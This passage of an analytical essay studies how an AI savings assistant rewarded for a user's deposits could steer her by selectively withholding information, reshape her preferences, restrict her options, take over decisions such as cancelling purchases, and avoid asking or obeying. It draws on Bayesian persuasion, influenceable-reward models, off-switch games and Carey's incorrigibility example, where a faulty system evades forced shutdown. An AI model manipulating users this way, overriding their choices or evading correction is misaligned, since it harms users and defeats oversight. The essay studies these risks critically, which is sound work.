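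The same thing can happen to Dana. So far she has spent money only for good reasons, but suppose that 80% of the purchases she is considering would turn out good and 20% bad, and that she can't tell which are which. Saving is still worth 10 to her, while a good purchase is worth 12 and a bad one 6. The assistant's reward is still 10 if she saves and 4 if she spends.

If $\mu$ is the probability she gives to a purchase being good, she is willing to save when

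$$12\mu + 6(1-\mu) \leq 10, \quad \text{that is, when } \mu \leq \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Without advice, $\mu$ is 0.8. Buying is then worth $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 6 = 10.8$, which is more than 10, so she always spends and the assistant gets 4.

If the assistant tells her everything it can find out, she saves only in the 20% of cases where the purchase is bad. The expected reward is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$. Her own expected value is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 12 = 11.6$. Full information therefore raises both.

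But the assistant can earn more by telling her less. Suppose it puts every purchase through a strict check, perhaps of reviews and return policies, and recommends saving whenever a purchase fails. Every bad purchase fails, and so does half of the good ones. Out of ten typical purchases, two are bad and eight are good, so six fail, of which four are good. When Dana hears that a purchase has failed, the probability that it is good is

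$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

That is just low enough for her to save. She now saves 60% of the time, and the expected reward is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$. Her own expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 12 = 10.8$, the same as she would get with no advice.

When a purchase passes the check, Dana buys it, as she would have anyway. When it fails, she considers saving and buying equally good, so following the advice gains her nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser's best strategy generally leaves the other person indifferent in this way. If Dana strictly preferred to save after a failed check, the assistant could fail a few more good purchases and she would still follow its advice.

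The assistant can't get a rational Dana to save more than 60% of the time. Her beliefs after hearing the results must average to 0.8, her starting belief, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. If she saves with probability $s$, her belief is at most 2/3 when she saves and at most 1 when she doesn't, so $\tfrac{2}{3}s + (1-s)$ must be at least 0.8, which gives $s \leq 0.6$.

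If Dana misunderstands the check, the assistant can steer her further. Suppose the check is so strict that every purchase fails, but she thinks only bad ones do. The assistant can then truthfully tell her "This purchase failed my check" every time, and she always saves.

| What the assistant does | Chance that Dana saves | Expected reward | Expected own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
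| Tells her everything | 0.2 | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Uses a strict check that she understands | 0.6 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Fails every purchase, and she thinks only bad ones fail | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A rule against false statements allows every row of this table. A broader rule against deception would exclude the last row, where Dana believes something false about the check. It would still allow the strict check in the third row, because she knows how that check works and her estimate of 2/3 is correct. The influence isn't hidden from her and she makes no mistake, so the strict check wouldn't be manipulation under either the hidden-influence account or Noggle's. It is still steering, because the assistant withholds information to raise its reward, and it leaves Dana 0.8 worse off than full information would.

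### What the example assumes

The 60% figure assumes that the assistant commits to its check before looking at any purchase and always reports the result. It also assumes that Dana knows how the check works, agrees that 80% of purchases are good, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Finally, it assumes that she does what the assistant prefers when saving and buying are equally good to her.

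The assumption about how Dana breaks ties hardly matters. If she broke them in favour of buying, the assistant could fail 49% of the good purchases instead of 50%. Her belief after a failed check would then be just below 2/3, and the expected reward would still be about 7.55.

Commitment matters more. Without a fixed rule, the assistant could recommend saving whenever it liked. It would then do so for every purchase, and a rational Dana would learn nothing from the recommendation and ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real advisers can often commit. American prosecutors, for example, have a legal duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the same outcomes are possible if the adviser can keep results private, as long as its choice of test is public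 and the other person can verify whatever it reports.

A trained assistant is arguably already committed to a rule, since the same model answers all its users until the next update. It is less likely that users know the rule, and the last row of the table shows how much worse Dana can do if she gets it wrong. Real users also don't update their beliefs perfectly. For instance, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. An assistant can steer users by exploiting such errors as well as by choosing what to report.

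The assistant may also be wrong about the user. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. Dana may similarly know her own shopping record better than her assistant does. If 85% of her purchases are good and the check still fails half of the good ones, then after a failed check she believes the chance that the purchase is good is about 0.74. That is too high for her to save, so she ignores the advice and the reward drops to 4. An assistant unsure of the true figure would do better to fail fewer good purchases, which would give Dana more useful information. But an assistant with a million users could soon learn the true figure.

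### Good advice changes choices too

Giving Dana full information raises her chance of saving from 0 to 0.2 and the assistant's reward from 4 to 5.2, and nobody would call that manipulation. So a change in her choice and a higher reward aren't enough to show that the assistant steered her.

The important question is whether the assistant would give the same advice regardless of how that advice affected its reward. Suppose the developer reverses the reward, so that the assistant gets 10 when Dana spends and 4 when she saves, while the purchases and her values stay the same. An assistant that tells her what it finds would still tell her the same things. One that gives whatever advice scores best would drop its strict check and say nothing, because she spends when left alone. Saying nothing now scores 10, against 8.8 for full information. Under either reward, the highest-scoring advice leaves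 Dana with 10.8, although the assistant could have given her 11.6.

Claudia Mills, a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, describes a similar difference between people. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason may work as well as a good one.

If the reward matched Dana's own value perfectly, the best-scoring assistant would tell her everything. Oddly, its excellent advice would still fail this criterion, because the assistant would stop telling her everything if the developer reversed the reward. I think that verdict is right about what the advice depends on, but it doesn't mean the advice is bad. Dana loses nothing as long as the reward matches her value. If the reward is a savings balance, the match fails for every good purchase, which is 80% of the time.

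Passing doesn't guarantee good conduct either, because a chatbot that learned flattery from internet text might flatter Dana just as much under either reward.

The criterion is also hard to apply to a finished assistant, because changing the reward after training has no effect on what the assistant does. A developer could train a second copy on the reversed reward and compare the two copies' advice about the same purchases. Wherever they disagree, at least one is responding to something other than the facts. It would take less work to ask the assistant only about purchases that the developer already knows to be good, since honest advice about those lowers the reward. An assistant with the strict check would advise Dana against half of these purchases.

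## Changing what users want

Dana's assistant has so far changed what she believes and chooses, but not how she ranks the results. She still thinks a flight to visit a sick parent is worth more than another deposit, so the assistant has to steer her again every month. If she came to rank saving above the flight, she would save without any steering.

Take the first version of the example, and suppose that steering earns 8.8 every month. The assistant could instead spend the first month telling Dana about people who retired at forty, which earns only 7.0, the same as balanced information. By the second month she has become thrifty Dana, who values saving at 10 and the flight at 6. She now always saves, which earns 10 a month. After $n$ months, the two approaches have earned

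$$\text{steering: } 8.8n \qquad \text{changing her preferences: } 7 + 10(n-1)$$

Changing her preferences pulls ahead in the third month. After six months it has earned 57, against 52.8 for steering.

Asking Dana about regrets wouldn't reveal the change, because thrifty Dana has none. Whenever she saves instead of taking the flight, she loses 2 by her old ranking and gains 4 by her new one. Her own value depends on her ranking, but she has now had two rankings, and the assistant produced the second.

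These numbers depend on the assumption that a month of stories can change what somebody wants. People's values do shift with their surroundings. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, cites evidence that emigrants' values tend to move towards those of their new country. But Salvi and colleagues' experiment on chatbot persuasion measured a single choice of book, and a lasting change in values is presumably much harder to produce.

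### Satisfied users and successful users

An older worry is that an assistant trained to satisfy users can score well by making them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that soothes a user's worries about her health instead of helping her eat better.

An assistant rewarded for Dana's savings has no incentive to make her content, since she may stop saving once she feels she has enough. It might earn the most reward if she checked her balance every night and never felt safe.

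Carroll and colleagues give an example with this structure, which they admit is somewhat implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his original goal does best by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he first wanted. Charlie rated his original situation at −1, but he rates the new one at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

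An assistant that infers what people want from their behaviour can make a related mistake. In *Heroin model*, an AI decides whether to force heroin on someone, who will desperately seek more if it does and moderately avoid the drug if it doesn't. The AI assumes that people act rationally on fixed preferences, and the only fixed preference that fits this behaviour is a strong liking for heroin if someone has forced it on you and a dislike otherwise. The AI therefore concludes that forcing the drug leads to the better result, although it would have left the person alone before it learned how people react.

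A commenter replied that the behaviour fits equally well with a preference under which everything after the injection is far worse, because an addict would still seek the drug. The AI's conclusion then depends on its starting assumptions. The objection looks correct, but if behaviour can't show whether the person is better off, the developer still has to decide that in some other way.

### A model of changing preferences

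Carroll and colleagues analyse these cases with what they call a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. The new model adds the person:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

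$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes whatever affects the person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule $T$ gives the probability of each next state and each next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. $R_\theta$ is how the person would rate an event while in cognitive state $\theta$. The developer still has to decide how to combine these ratings into a training objective.

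Each version of a person can also rate what would happen to another version. For example, you can say today what you would want your friends to do if you ever joined a cult.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare an assistant's policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Under inaction, the person's cognitive states would develop along various paths with various probabilities. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

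$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. If the highest-scoring advice made Dana anxious, that would count, even if her anxiety didn't increase the reward. The inaction baseline can be hard to measure, though, because if Dana has used the app for years, nobody knows what she would want without it.

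A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the ratings of every cognitive state that the person could reach. Bob is the main example. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates the content at −100 and inaction at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the content at 100 and inaction at −100. If he starts as his ordinary self, three steps add up as follows:

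| What the system does | Rated by ordinary Bob | Rated by conspiracy-theorist Bob | Rated by whoever Bob is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy content | −300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last column, showing Bob the content scores −100 at the first step, because ordinary Bob still judges that step, and 100 at each later step. After two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for inaction. From the third step on, converting Bob has the higher total.

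Carroll and colleagues point out that using the last column to justify converting Bob assumes that ratings add up over time and that both Bobs rate on the same scale. They also give a case in which adding up ratings looks worse, because the sum favours influence that neither version of the person wants. The person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Under the influence, the person rates them at 25 and 20, so both versions prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$.

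The original person's ratings may not always be the right ones to use. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but once she has some energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, yet many people would side with ordinary Bob and with energetic Diana. If those people are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

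Using the original person's ratings also creates a problem in the case of Derek, an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Living as a poet would make him hate it and lose the ambition. An assistant that serves his original ambition would still get him writing and keep him at it, even though he would then rate every further step at −10.

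Carroll and colleagues consider this undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree. Derek did want to write poetry even if it made him less happy, and a friend might reasonably help him begin, but encouraging him forever is harder to defend.

### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would favour for Derek, and for Bob if he starts as his ordinary self and the AI has at least three steps.

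| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours turning people into versions that give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Can block later changes of mind or leave the later person miserable |
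| Natural shifts reward | The versions the person would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person's cognitive states develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits little beyond inaction |
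| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Limits what the AI can do, and still favours influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, for everything | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose, and the choice can still favour influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

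According to Carroll and colleagues, training on human approval resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. Asking users weeks later whether they regret a decision works the same way.

A savings balance is most like a privileged reward, since it ranks results the same way whatever Dana comes to want. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with a privileged reward that leads to good behaviour, but choosing one is difficult. The assistant's developer has in effect chosen a ranking that Dana doesn't share now but would if she became thrifty. One alternative is to use what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put her in that condition and ask her.

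Fixing the ranking doesn't remove the incentive to change what Dana wants either. A deposit has the same value to the developer whatever her preferences are, but those preferences still affect whether she makes it.

Suppose the developer used Dana's present ranking instead. The assistant would no longer gain by making her thrifty, but it could gain by keeping her from changing her mind. If she had a child and decided to save for school fees rather than fly, an assistant tied to her old ranking would score higher by talking her out of it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking her for a new ranking every year might not help. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system started and it had kept him one, he would ask for more of the same.

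### A veto for every version of the person

With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to permit good influence without deciding which version of a person is right. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable version likes it at least as much as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that version $\theta$ would expect to give the policy's results. The assistant must pick a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

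For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but the present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may encourage either career.

The test gives mixed results in the example with the strict check, where 80% of Dana's purchases are good. The present Dana still values saving at 10, a good purchase at 12 and a bad one at 6. The thrifty Dana would value them at 10, 6 and 3.

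| What the assistant does | Chance that Dana saves | Value to the present Dana | Value to thrifty Dana | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Tells her everything | 0.2 | 11.6 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Uses the strict check | 0.6 | 10.8 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Makes her thrifty | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | No |

The test permits honest advice. It forbids making Dana thrifty, because the present Dana would lose 0.8. It also permits the strict check, even though the present Dana would do better with full information. Pareto efficiency doesn't rule out the strict check either, because thrifty Dana prefers it to full information. The test therefore rules out an assistant that is worse for Dana than having none, but it allows one that withholds most of the help it could give.

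In other cases the test is too strict. Ordinary Bob loses 100 from any conspiracy content, so the test only allows the system to leave him alone. Diana's trainer couldn't nudge her even once. Which versions of a person get a veto also depends on how the assistant could change that person. If it could turn Dana into a compulsive gambler, its advice would have to suit the gambler too. The more ways an assistant can change people, the less the test may allow it to do for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

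Their examples are tiny and prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume the developer knows how every version of the person would rate everything. This assumption strengthens the argument, because the versions disagree even when nobody is uncertain about what they want.

### Which changes are legitimate

A ban on changing what people want would rule out much of education and therapy. A literature course can leave students wanting to read books they used to find dull, and a therapist may help change what a patient wants from other people. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes seem fine and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect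 how values change.

A therapy chatbot could easily prevent a legitimate change in what a user wants. Carroll and colleagues describe one that learns a user's preferences at the start and then serves them. If the user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them without it.

People's deepest values seem to change, not only their beliefs about how to serve them. It seems wrong, for example, to describe a new parent's love for a child as a discovery about how to get something the parent wanted all along. Dana's case may be different. Perhaps she always wanted security and has learned that saving provides it, in which case the change would be legitimate if what she learned was true. But existing methods for learning what people want don't cleanly separate their preferences from their beliefs.

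Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by whether people consider themselves better off afterwards. Sunstein (2017) concedes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this criterion is somewhat ambiguous. It is easiest to apply when a nudge helps people satisfy clear preferences they already had.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem about nudges that change people's values, which Pettigrew illustrates with adoption. A man slightly prefers not to have children, but the government nudges him into adopting, and he comes to love his child. He is now glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values, and the same would be true of thrifty Dana and conspiracy-theorist Bob.

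Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would exclude all three cases. Pettigrew argues that this isn't enough. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If she adopts, she will value them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, yet adopting would replace a life she values at 120 with one she will value at 12.

Pettigrew therefore averages the values of a person's present and future selves, and considers a nudge legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after. If the woman gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores

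$$0.75 \times 128 + 0.25 \times 12 = 99$$

Remaining child-free scores 120 because her values then stay the same, so nudging her to adopt is illegitimate. However, the nudge would count as unambiguously desirable, since both versions of her prefer adopting.

The disagreement depends on whether different versions of a person rate things on the same scale. If they do, the fall from 120 to 12 is a serious loss. If they don't, we can only compare which option each version prefers.

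But comparing their ratings can favor extreme changes. In the first version of Dana's example, balanced information leaves her with an expected own value of 11. Becoming thrifty would score 10, because she values saving at 10 both before and after, so it fails Pettigrew's test. If the assistant instead made her love saving so much that she valued it at 20, the weighted average would be $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 20 = 12.5$, and the change would pass. Pettigrew accepts a similar result for the reluctant father. If he values parenthood at only 8 beforehand but at 128 afterwards, the same weights give 38 for adopting and 12 for remaining child-free.

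People often haven't decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose to weigh their future selves in a way that favours the nudge. Without that evidence, it would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects to governments having this power, not to a loss of autonomy, since people may endorse their new ends on reflection. He suggests the objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant manages money for millions of people could well be such an actor.

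In *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, Porat is more willing to let governments change preferences. He argues that doing so can sometimes improve welfare more than satisfying people's existing preferences, and identifies seven kinds of case in which the usual objections are weaker. But he is discussing deliberate changes, whereas rewarding an assistant for users' savings could make users thriftier without anyone having decided that they should be.

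Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, especially with technology that adapts to them. They want AI alignment to govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. If they are right, a developer can't leave Dana's preferences alone and needs a view about which ways of changing them are acceptable.

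A good teacher and a cult recruiter may both leave people grateful, so we can't tell them apart by whether people approve afterwards. How they change people probably matters more. A good history teacher gives pupils reasons to care about evidence, lets them argue back, and would teach the same facts if the school paid for a different conclusion. Dana's assistant, by contrast, chose its stories about early retirement because they led to deposits.

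## Restricting options and taking over decisions

An assistant can also raise its reward while leaving Dana's beliefs and preferences alone, by changing what she is able to do. *Restricting* means removing or hiding options that she would otherwise have, or making them more costly. *Taking over* means making or carrying out the decision in her place. Her savings assistant could do any of the following:

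- She asks how to reach her sick parent, and it lists trains and coaches but leaves out the flight.
- It moves her spare money into an account that takes 30 days to pay out.
- She buys a ticket, and it cancels the purchase while a refund is still possible.
- It fills in and sends a form that commits her to monthly deposits, without asking her.

The assistant restricts Dana's options with the incomplete list and the slow account, and it takes over her decisions when it cancels the purchase and sends the form. The incomplete list is close to steering, because she can still search for flights herself. But if she arranges all her travel through the assistant, leaving out the flight has much the same effect as removing it.

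An assistant can make a decision for Dana even if she gives the final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that, in delegated work, choosing whether to use something an AI has made doesn't by itself give a user control over what that thing does. If Dana presses "confirm" on a ten-page savings form without reading it, she has agreed to send it, but the assistant chose the amount.

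### Paternalism

Blocking a purchase for Dana's own good looks like paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because you believe that doing so will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good.

A locked account meets the first two conditions unless Dana asked for the lock herself. The third condition concerns motive, and training can strengthen a habit of locking accounts without giving the assistant any view about Dana's welfare, although the developer may have one. If a bank rewards the assistant for savings because deposits are profitable, the lock isn't paternalism, but Dana still loses the same option. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a slightly broader definition, which covers both limiting people's liberty and interfering with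 their decision-making, and includes acts that are indifferent to their values. It still requires that the aim is the person's own good.

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* that society may compel adults only to protect other people. Their own good, he writes, "is not a sufficient warrant". He also calls for much more effort to promote the good of others. He would presumably let the assistant argue with Dana about the ticket but not cancel it.

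Mill gives the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, nobody can warn the man because he speaks only Japanese. *Soft paternalism* permits stopping him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, he may. *Hard paternalism* sometimes permits stopping him even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg took the soft view. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it is intervening temporarily to establish whether their conduct is voluntary.

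On the soft view, the assistant could hold Dana's payment for an hour while it checks whether she knows her rent is due tomorrow. If she knows and still wants the ticket, it would have to release the money.

Dworkin also separates interference with people's means from interference with their ends. If the assistant holds the payment because Dana has misread her balance, it corrects a factual mistake and helps her do what she wants. But if it holds the payment because she values the flight more than a deposit, it overrides what she wants. An assistant rewarded for her balance gets the same reward in either case.

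### When taking over would help Dana

In the first version of the example, Dana spends only for good reasons. A paternalist will doubt that. Suppose a share $m$ of her spending choices are mistakes, worth 6 to her instead of 12, so that spending is worth $12 - 6m$ on average. With balanced information she saves half the time, and her expected own value is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (12 - 6m) = 11 - 3m$$

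If the assistant takes over completely and always saves for her, she gets 10. Taking over therefore helps her only if $m$ is more than one third. If a fifth of her spending choices are mistakes, she loses 0.4, and if half of them are, she gains 0.5. The threshold is the same for steering and for the imperfect takeover in Dana's first table, because all three replace some of her spending with saving.

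The recorded reward is 10 for saving and 4 for spending, whether or not the purchase is a mistake, so it doesn't depend on $m$. At every $m$, the takeover in that table earns 9.94 and balanced information earns 7.0. The assistant therefore has the same incentive to take over whether Dana always makes a mistake or never does. It can't learn from this reward when to practise *deference*, which means leaving the decision to her even when it predicts a lower reward.

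### Asking first

Between taking over and doing nothing, the assistant could ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show when asking is the better choice. In their game, a robot is considering an action and can take it at once, propose it and wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U_a$ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know $U_a$. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead when $U_a$ is positive and switches it off when $U_a$ is negative. The three choices are worth

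$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U_a] \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } \mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$$

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad, because the robot will learn which from the human's answer.

Now suppose Dana is about to buy something, and her assistant is considering moving the money into savings first. That gains her 4 if the purchase is a mistake and loses her 2 if it isn't. Suppose also that a question from the assistant makes her stop and think, after which she always judges correctly. If $m$ is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, then compared with doing nothing:

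| What the assistant does | Gain in Dana's own value | At $m = 0.2$ | At $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the money | $4m - 2(1-m)$ | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Asks her first | $4m$ | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Moving the money beats doing nothing once $m$ is above one third, as before. But asking beats both unless the assistant is already certain.

This result depends on Dana's judgment. If she answers correctly only with probability $r$, asking gains her $4mr - 2(1-m)(1-r)$. Asking then beats moving the money only if $r$ is above two thirds when $m$ is 0.5, or above about 95% when $m$ is 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot is certain what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

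Their calculations for fallible humans assumed particular kinds of uncertainty and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Its formulas imply that an AI does better to act without asking when the expected loss from good actions the person would wrongly stop is greater than the expected harm from bad actions she would rightly stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses machine-learning models that learn a fallible person's values from her choices. The paper also finds that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her values.

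### What an outcome reward changes

The case for asking depends on Dana's answer being evidence about what is good for her. But an assistant rewarded for her savings gains 6 by moving the money, however much the purchase was worth to her. If it asks first and she judges correctly, she agrees only when the purchase is a mistake, so the assistant gains $6m$ on average. It therefore earns more by not asking whenever $m$ is below 1. Measured by savings, every refusal is an error, even when Dana's judgment is perfect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that if an agent treats its goal as settled, human intervention is only interference and can't correct it.

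An assistant told that its goal might be wrong must also be able to revise its estimate of that goal based on Dana's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one.

The assistant may still have other reasons to ask. Dana might know that a bill is due tomorrow and that moving the money would lower her balance by triggering an overdraft fee. She might also stop using an assistant that never asks. But the reward gives it no reason to ask whether the flight matters to her.

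A better measure, one that also counted Dana's later regret, could restore some of the value of asking her. If she said "no, I really need that ticket," the assistant would expect a lower reward for blocking the purchase. It would then have a reason to listen, at least until it could predict her regret better than she could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their game, where the robot can learn what the human values only from her answer. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

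### Should a robot obey?

Even an assistant that learns people's values from what they ask for has some reason to disobey them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that receives an order at each step, infers from all the orders so far what the person values, and does what seems best for her. They prove that the best robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys, unless the person is perfectly rational. Their simulated robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

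This proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. If the model leaves something out, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than if it obeyed every order. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, which is the safer error. An assistant whose model counts only savings as good is an extreme case of missing features, since nothing in the model could justify buying a flight.

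Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot first obeys for a while, perhaps for ten orders, and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the person's first. In theory, a robot with a good model nearly always follows a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something and that it should keep obeying. They want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience for now.

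Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a system's incentive to obey people can disappear just when they need it. In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the system counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever she orders. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she could gain.

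Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the faulty system decides whether to comply. If a forced shutdown is built in, she can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the system can avoid the situations in which the forced shutdown works. A rule that Dana's assistant must ask before moving money would have the same weakness if the assistant could stall until the ticket sold out.

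An assistant with accurate beliefs may also have good reason to act without asking if it knows things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

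| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The user does better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code, which might crash their computer.

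Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. Surprisingly, giving the person more information can make it best for the assistant to ask less often. They assume that answering takes no effort, which overstates the benefit of asking people who are tired of confirmation messages. They also consider only a single decision.

An assistant that can read Dana's accounts and messages may know more than she does about her finances, but it can't learn from her bank balance how much she wants to see her parent. Its developer could easily mistake its knowledge of her finances for a reason to let it stop asking her.

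### The case for stepping in

People often make the predictable mistake of giving too much weight to immediate benefits. Suppose Dana counts later benefits at half their value. Saving her money would bring a later benefit worth 10, but it feels like 5, so she buys something worth 6 now. She may be well informed and still regret the purchase later.

AI Futures' *Protect Me From What AI Wants?* describes a voice assistant that refuses to play another episode and nudges the user towards bed, because sleep better fits the user's stated long-term goals. The paper borrows a contrast between each person's far-sighted planner and short-sighted doer. An assistant that always obeys the doer isn't obviously respecting the user. The paper also reports that 80% of people in Sweden use social media, but fewer than a quarter consider it a valuable way to spend time.

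Addiction strengthens the case for intervening, since people who lose control over a drug or gambling habit may have less freedom later if no one intervenes now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar argument to Mill, who wouldn't allow people to sell themselves into slavery. It also suggests that people might reasonably agree to compulsory seat belts because they know they neglect the future.

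The one-third threshold can be much too high in an emergency. It is the value Dana loses when the assistant blocks a good purchase, divided by the difference in value between a good purchase and a mistake, or $2/6$. If the mistake is sending her rent money to a fraudster, which is worth −20 to her, the threshold falls to $2/32$, or about 6%. A short hold on the payment would then be easy to defend, even if the payment were probably legitimate.

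The assistant also doesn't have to block everything. Suppose it stops 80% of Dana's mistakes and 20% of her good purchases. Its average effect on the value of a purchase is

$$0.8m \times 4 - 0.2(1-m) \times 2 = 3.6m - 0.4$$

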